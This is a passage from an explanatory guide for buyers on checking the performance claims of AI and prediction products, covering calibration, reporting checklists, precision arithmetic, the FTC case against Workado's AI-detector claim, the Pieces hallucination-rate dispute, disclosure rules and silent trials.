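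A calibration plot shows the observed share of positives against the scores, so a perfectly calibrated model follows the diagonal. Reports often include two numbers with it, the ratio of observed to predicted positives and the calibration slope. The slope is below 1 when the scores are too extreme and above 1 when they are not extreme enough. For the ovarian tumour model ADNEX, the ratio was 1.23 and the slope was 0.93 (interval 0.83 to 1.05), so the spread of its scores was about right and the main fault was that they were too low.

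The plot is still necessary, because errors in different bands can cancel out. Suppose the example classifier gave band 1 a score of 0.478 instead of 0.678, and band 3 a score of 0.104 instead of 0.066. It would predict 59 too few positives in band 1 and 59 too many in band 3, so the ratio of observed to predicted would be exactly 1. The ranking and the AUC wouldn't change. But at r = 10 the threshold is 9.1%, so the product would flag band 3, which would raise the cost from 1,975 to 2,400.

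A seller may instead report that a statistical test found no significant miscalibration. Van Calster and colleagues warn against relying on such tests, because a badly calibrated model can easily pass in a small sample and a model with only trivial miscalibration can fail in a very large one.

They also mention an early rule of thumb that a test set needs at least 100 to 200 cases in its smaller class, though more exact calculations now exist. They advise against comparing models using figures from different datasets. The second Epic sepsis model had an AUC of 0.82 in Michigan and 0.92 at a health system in Ohio, so a gap of 0.10 between the AUCs in two brochures may come entirely from differences between the hospitals where the models were tested.

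For published studies, checklists cover most of this. TRIPOD+AI, updated in 2024, covers studies that develop or evaluate prediction models, whatever the statistical method, and STARD-AI covers studies that compare an AI diagnostic test with a reference diagnosis. Both list what researchers should report. A study can follow them and still have a poor design, which is why Moons and colleagues built PROBAST+AI. It has 18 questions for judging a model's evaluation, covering the participants, inputs, outcome and analysis.

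PROBAST+AI assesses risk of bias separately from applicability, a distinction buyers often miss. An unbiased test at a referral hospital may say little about how a model will perform at a village clinic. Moons and colleagues add that bias can push a result in either direction, and that the use of prediction models in healthcare is largely unregulated. Journals can require a checklist, but companies don't have to follow one in their brochures.

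### Rebuilding a buyer's results from a brochure

Suppose a seller advertises 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity, and the buyer expects 1% of its cases to be positive. The easiest way to work out the precision is to imagine 10,000 cases, of which 100 are positive and 9,900 are negative. The product flags 90 of the positives and 1,980 of the negatives. Precision is therefore 90 / 2,070, or about 4%, which means 22 false alarms for every true one.

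The same numbers give the range of r in which the product is worth having. Compared with flagging nobody, it prevents 90 misses but adds 1,980 false alarms, so it is better only if r is above 22. Compared with flagging everybody, it avoids 7,920 false alarms but misses 10 positives, so it is better only if r is below 792. A buyer who thinks a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm would therefore do better flagging nobody than using the product.

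A reader can work out much less from accuracy alone, because it combines misses and false alarms. With 95% accuracy at a prevalence of 5%, the product makes 500 errors in 10,000 cases. If all 500 are misses, it flags nobody, but if all 500 are false alarms, it finds every positive and has a precision of 50%. If the seller also reports a sensitivity of 60%, the reader can work out that there are 200 misses and 300 false alarms.

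Some sellers quote precision, which can't travel to another population until the buyer converts it:

false positive rate = sensitivity × (1 − precision) / precision × prevalence / (1 − prevalence)

The prevalence in this calculation is the one in the seller's test set. On the balanced version of the example test set, B has a sensitivity of 70% and a precision of 93%, which gives a false positive rate of 5.3%. A buyer with 5% positives would then calculate a precision of about 41%, close to the 42% that B achieves. A buyer who wrongly assumed that the test set had 5% positives would calculate a false positive rate of 0.3% and expect a far better product.

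These calculations assume that sensitivity and specificity will be the same at the buyer's site, which is often optimistic. A cautious buyer repeats them with the lower and upper confidence limits for sensitivity and specificity. For the Aidoc triage software described earlier, whose measured precision was 22%, the lower limits give a precision of about 16% and the upper limits about 32%.

The NHS gives its own buyers similar advice in *Does this product perform in line with the manufacturer's claims*. It tells them to pay attention to the threshold, ask for results on data the model hasn't seen, and compare the product with whatever it will replace, including human judgement. That comparison can change the assessment. If staff already find 80 of the 100 positives, including 75 of the 90 the product finds, the product adds only 15, and its 1,980 false alarms come to 132 for each extra positive.

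The same guide calls the AUC helpful because it doesn't depend on the threshold. It does help in comparing models on the same data, but a buyer who has only an AUC can't do any of the arithmetic above.

### Workado's 98% claim

Arithmetic also can't correct a figure that comes from the wrong kind of test. Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale, sold a detector that marked sentences in red, orange or green according to how machine-written they looked. Its advertisements claimed that the detector was 98.3% accurate on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard, and that it had been trained on blog posts, Wikipedia and essays. One presented false alarms as a feature, saying the detector "will even flag human-written text as AI if it sounds robotic".

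The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive advertising, gave a different account in its complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*. According to the FTC, Workado did not build or train the model; students in Norway made it for an undergraduate thesis and put it online for anyone to use. They trained it on abstracts of research papers, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and never on text from the other programs that Workado named. Workado then advertised the students' result on academic text without testing the detector on the marketing copy its customers submitted.

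The students had also tested other kinds of writing and published the results.

| Test text | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Academic | 98.3% | accuracy |
| Non-academic, human and machine-written | 74.5% at best | accuracy |
| Non-academic, machine-written only | 53.2% | sensitivity |

The FTC didn't always distinguish accuracy from sensitivity, the share of machine-written text that a detector catches. Its April 2025 press release called 53% the "accuracy rate" on general-purpose content, and its complaint compared the detector with a coin toss. In the non-academic test, 53.2% was the detector's sensitivity and 74.5% was its accuracy. If that test had equal numbers of human and machine-written texts, and both results came from the same version of the model, specificity was 2 × 74.5 − 53.2, or about 96%. The detector would then have missed nearly half of the machine-written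 text but wrongly flagged only about 4% of the human-written text, compared with half for a coin toss.

The comparison is fair for marketers who used the detector to see whether their own AI-written copy would pass as human. They submitted only positives, so for them accuracy equals sensitivity. For an editor who receives articles, a tenth of them machine-written, the detector's precision would be about 58%. That is poor grounds for rejecting a writer's work, but much better than the 10% precision of flagging articles by coin flip.

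*Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) describes a settlement with the FTC that bars the company from making any claim about how well its AI-detection products work unless it has competent and reliable evidence, sufficient in "quantity, quality, and timeliness". Workado must keep that evidence, describe it on its website within a day of making a claim, and email eligible customers about the settlement. The order covers detectors of AI images and video as well as text, and lasts for 20 years. None of the nine provisions in the FTC's summary requires a payment. The FTC approved the final order by three votes to none.

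The order doesn't name a metric or a test set. A company bound by it could probably still advertise an accuracy figure from a balanced test, as long as the test texts resembled its customers' own and the company described the evidence. Customers would then have to work out the precision themselves.

### Error rates for products that write text

Products that write summaries or reports have no flags to count, so sellers usually quote errors per unit of text. A rate of one error per 1,000 sentences sounds very low. But if errors are independent, the chance that a document of 200 sentences has at least one is

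1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ = 18%.

If 0.1% of sentences contain an error and errors are independent, a ten-sentence note has a 1% chance of containing at least one, and a 1,000-sentence report has a 63% chance. Independence is a strong assumption, since a program that misreads a patient's age may repeat the mistake. If errors came in groups of four, about 5% of 200-sentence documents would contain any, compared with 18% if errors were independent. The buyer should therefore ask for the share of documents with at least one error, measured on documents of the length it will use.

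Pieces Technologies sold hospitals a program that summarizes patients' condition and treatment for staff. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of fewer than one per 100,000, without saying 100,000 of what. A hallucination is a statement that the program made up. In September 2024 the Texas Attorney General announced an agreement with the company and said an investigation had found that it made deceptive claims about accuracy. At least four major Texas hospitals had been giving the program their patients' data in real time.

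The meaning of the rate depends on its unit. If the unit is a summary, one patient in 100,000 gets a severe error. If it is a word, and a summary has 300 words, about one patient in 330 does. Confirming either rate would take a lot of work. By the earlier 3/n rule for tests that find no errors, showing a rate below one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 units with no severe error. Reading 300,000 summaries at five minutes each would take clinicians 25,000 hours.

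The rate also depends on how "severe" is defined, since a stricter definition lowers it without changing any summary. Reviewers miss errors too, and if they catch only half, the true rate is twice the reported one. The count may also exclude omissions. A summary that leaves out a penicillin allergy may contain no false sentence, yet it could do more harm than one with a wrong date.

According to Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement*, Pieces agreed to disclose its products' accuracy truthfully and to make sure hospital staff know how far to rely on them. But the company denied wrongdoing, said it had stated its hallucination rate accurately, and accused the Attorney General, Ken Paxton, of misrepresenting the agreement in his press release. Outsiders can't tell which side is right about the rate without knowing what the 100,000 units were, who reviewed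 them and which errors the reviewers called severe.

### What the law requires in December 2026

The FTC and the Texas Attorney General acted under general laws against deceiving customers, which work slowly. Workado's advertisements ran from November 2022 or earlier until June 2024, and the FTC issued its final complaint in August 2025. Rules requiring sellers to disclose performance before a sale would help buyers sooner, but neither the European Union nor the United States currently has a general rule of this kind that is likely to remain in force.

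Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires the instructions for a high-risk AI system to declare its accuracy levels and the relevant metrics. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, education, credit, policing and medicine. The requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed it days beforehand. The law firm Steptoe says in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* that the delay covers the whole block of high-risk requirements, including Article 15. According to the National Law Review, stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring or credit, now have until 2 December 2027. Systems inside products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, have until August 2028.

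Even then, the article leaves the choice of metric to the seller. The makers of C could declare an accuracy of 96%, and a regulator would have to argue that the figure wasn't relevant. If the seller also declared the counts and the threshold, there would be much less to argue about.

In the United States, by contrast, makers of certified health-record software have had to give users 31 facts about any predictive tool they supply with it, such as a sepsis alert, since January 2025. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on the change, lists some of them: the tool's intended population, its training data, how its makers validated it and how well it performs. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification, called this information a "model card".

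In December 2025 ONC proposed to drop the model card. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) counts 34 of the 60 certification criteria that the agency wanted to remove. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, reports that ONC scaled this back to 14. The final rule still drops the model card, as Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*.

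The final rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), was due for publication on 28 October and takes effect on 27 December 2026, apart from a few amendments that start on 1 January 2027. ONC argues that lighter rules will give developers more time for their customers' needs and increase competition, giving hospitals more choice. That may be true of much of the rule, but it is a weaker argument for dropping the model card, because hospitals can't choose well between two sepsis alerts without knowing how each performed.

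The loss is also smaller than it looks, because the requirement covered only tools supplied with certified software. A company selling a separate product never had to comply. A hospital can still ask for every item, but it will need some bargaining power to get an answer.

### A silent trial

A buyer can also produce its own figures by running a silent trial, in which the product runs on the buyer's live cases and records its scores, but staff don't see them. This is a harder test than running the model on old records, because the model has only the information that has arrived so far. An old record may list a laboratory result under the time a nurse drew the blood, which can let the model use the result hours before it reached the doctors.

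The trial is also the last chance to get clean labels, because live alerts can affect which patients count as positive.

The buyer should first write down the model version, the threshold, the definition of a positive and the trial's end date. The number of positives needed determines how long the trial has to run. At a prevalence of 5%, collecting 100 positives takes about 2,000 cases. Where positives are much rarer, a small hospital would have to pool its trial with other hospitals. The buyer can avoid most of the labelling work by labelling every flagged case and only a random sample of the rest.

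Suppose a buyer runs the example classifier silently at B on 2,000 cases, 100 of them positive. Based on the seller's figures, the buyer expects 70 true flags and 95 false alarms, but gets 60 true flags and 180 false alarms.

| | Seller's figures | Silent trial |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 165 | 240 |
| Sensitivity | 70% | 60% (interval 50–69%) |
| Specificity | 95% | 90.5% |
| Precision | 42% | 25% |
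| Total cost at r = 5 | 245 | 380 |
| Cost with no product | 500 | 500 |

The product is still better than nothing, but it saves less than half the amount calculated from the seller's figures. The buyer would have had a warning in the first week, when the product flagged 12% of cases instead of 8%. The buyer should check calibration next, because the scores may be too high for its patients, which recalibration can fix. If the ranking itself is worse, the buyer will need a better model.

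Cabitza and colleagues want this checking to continue after the product goes live, since patients, treatments and equipment change. They list monitoring among the steps that developers of medical models mostly neglect. A silent trial can't show whether staff will respond to the alerts, so testing that requires a live pilot.

### Terms to put in the contract

The results of a trial bind nobody unless the contract refers to them. A useful term names the metric, the data and the threshold together. For the example classifier, it might read:

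"Version 1, with a cutoff of 0.167, will keep the weighted total of errors on all adult admissions to the buyer's hospitals below 60% of the total with no product in each quarter. A missed positive counts as five false alarms. Two doctors who have not seen the scores will decide which cases are positive."

The silent trial above would fail this test, since 380 is 76% of 500.

Other terms protect the buyer's ability to check. The buyer should own the stored scores as well as the flags, because it needs the scores to recalibrate or try another threshold. The seller should announce updates in advance and run the old and new versions on the same recent cases. The contract also needs a rule for cases that nobody can settle, and a refund large enough to matter. New York recovered only half a per cent of fees for missed gunshots.

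Sellers can fairly object to a term like this because they don't control which cases the buyer receives. If prevalence fell from 5% to 1%, as in the earlier example, then at r = 5 even the best threshold would cost 80% as much as having no product. The seller would break its promise even though the model worked exactly as before. The guarantee should therefore state the range of prevalence in which it holds, say 4% to 8%, and oblige both parties to choose a new threshold and a new limit when prevalence falls outside it.
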